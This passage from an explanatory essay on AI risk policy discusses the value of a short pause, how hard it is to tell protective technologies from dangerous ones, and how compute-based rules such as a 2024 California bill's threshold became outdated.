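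Buterin thinks a short pause could still be extremely valuable, because people work differently in an emergency. He suggests that a year of "wartime" effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. In the example, a hundred years of extra safety work would reduce the risk to almost nothing, while tripling the effort, as in the table, leaves it at 27%. The case for a short pause therefore depends on how much urgency speeds up safety research, which may need original ideas more than staff.

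### Telling protection from danger

All of these attempts assume that people know which technologies are protective. Nielsen doubts that they often do. His example is a missile shield, which seems obviously defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. A rival may also attack before the shield is ready. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack seem offensive, yet they are meant to deter anyone from starting a war.

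Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments influence over their users' thoughts. Vaccines protect people, but an army could also vaccinate its own soldiers and then use the disease as a weapon. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, among the technologies that people should not develop, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Nielsen has found that many people think it is obvious whether such technologies are helpful or dangerous, but they disagree about which.

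Experts can also miss a danger. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his book secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

The history of refrigerants shows how hard it can be to choose a safer technology, even when people act responsibly. Ammonia was dangerous. CFCs avoided that danger but damaged the ozone layer. HFCs spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. Each replacement was probably still an improvement given what people knew at the time, and the harms appeared slowly enough for governments to correct them. A similar mistake with a technology that could cause irreversible harm within weeks would be much more serious.

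Sandberg accepts that prediction is often unreliable but thinks it is easier in some cases. People could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Experiments designed to make a dangerous virus spread more easily are also clearly risky. Prediction is easier still if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, so that people can see its effects before it becomes powerful. A rapid acceleration in AI would remove both advantages.

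Rules can become outdated for the same reason. Buterin describes a 2024 California bill that would have applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. He defended the bill's aims against some critics, and the threshold had seemed a reasonable way to identify the most dangerous systems. It began to fail within about a year, as the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million and developers started to spend more of their computing power on running models than on training them.

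Nielsen does not conclude that people should stop trying. Better aircraft engineering and fire-resistant building materials clearly reduce risk, and even an imperfect ban can help, just as a door lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. When a technology's effect on risk is less certain, he recommends that funders regularly ask independent people with different backgrounds to reassess it. A grant for protective research would then come up for review whenever its results began to help the other side.
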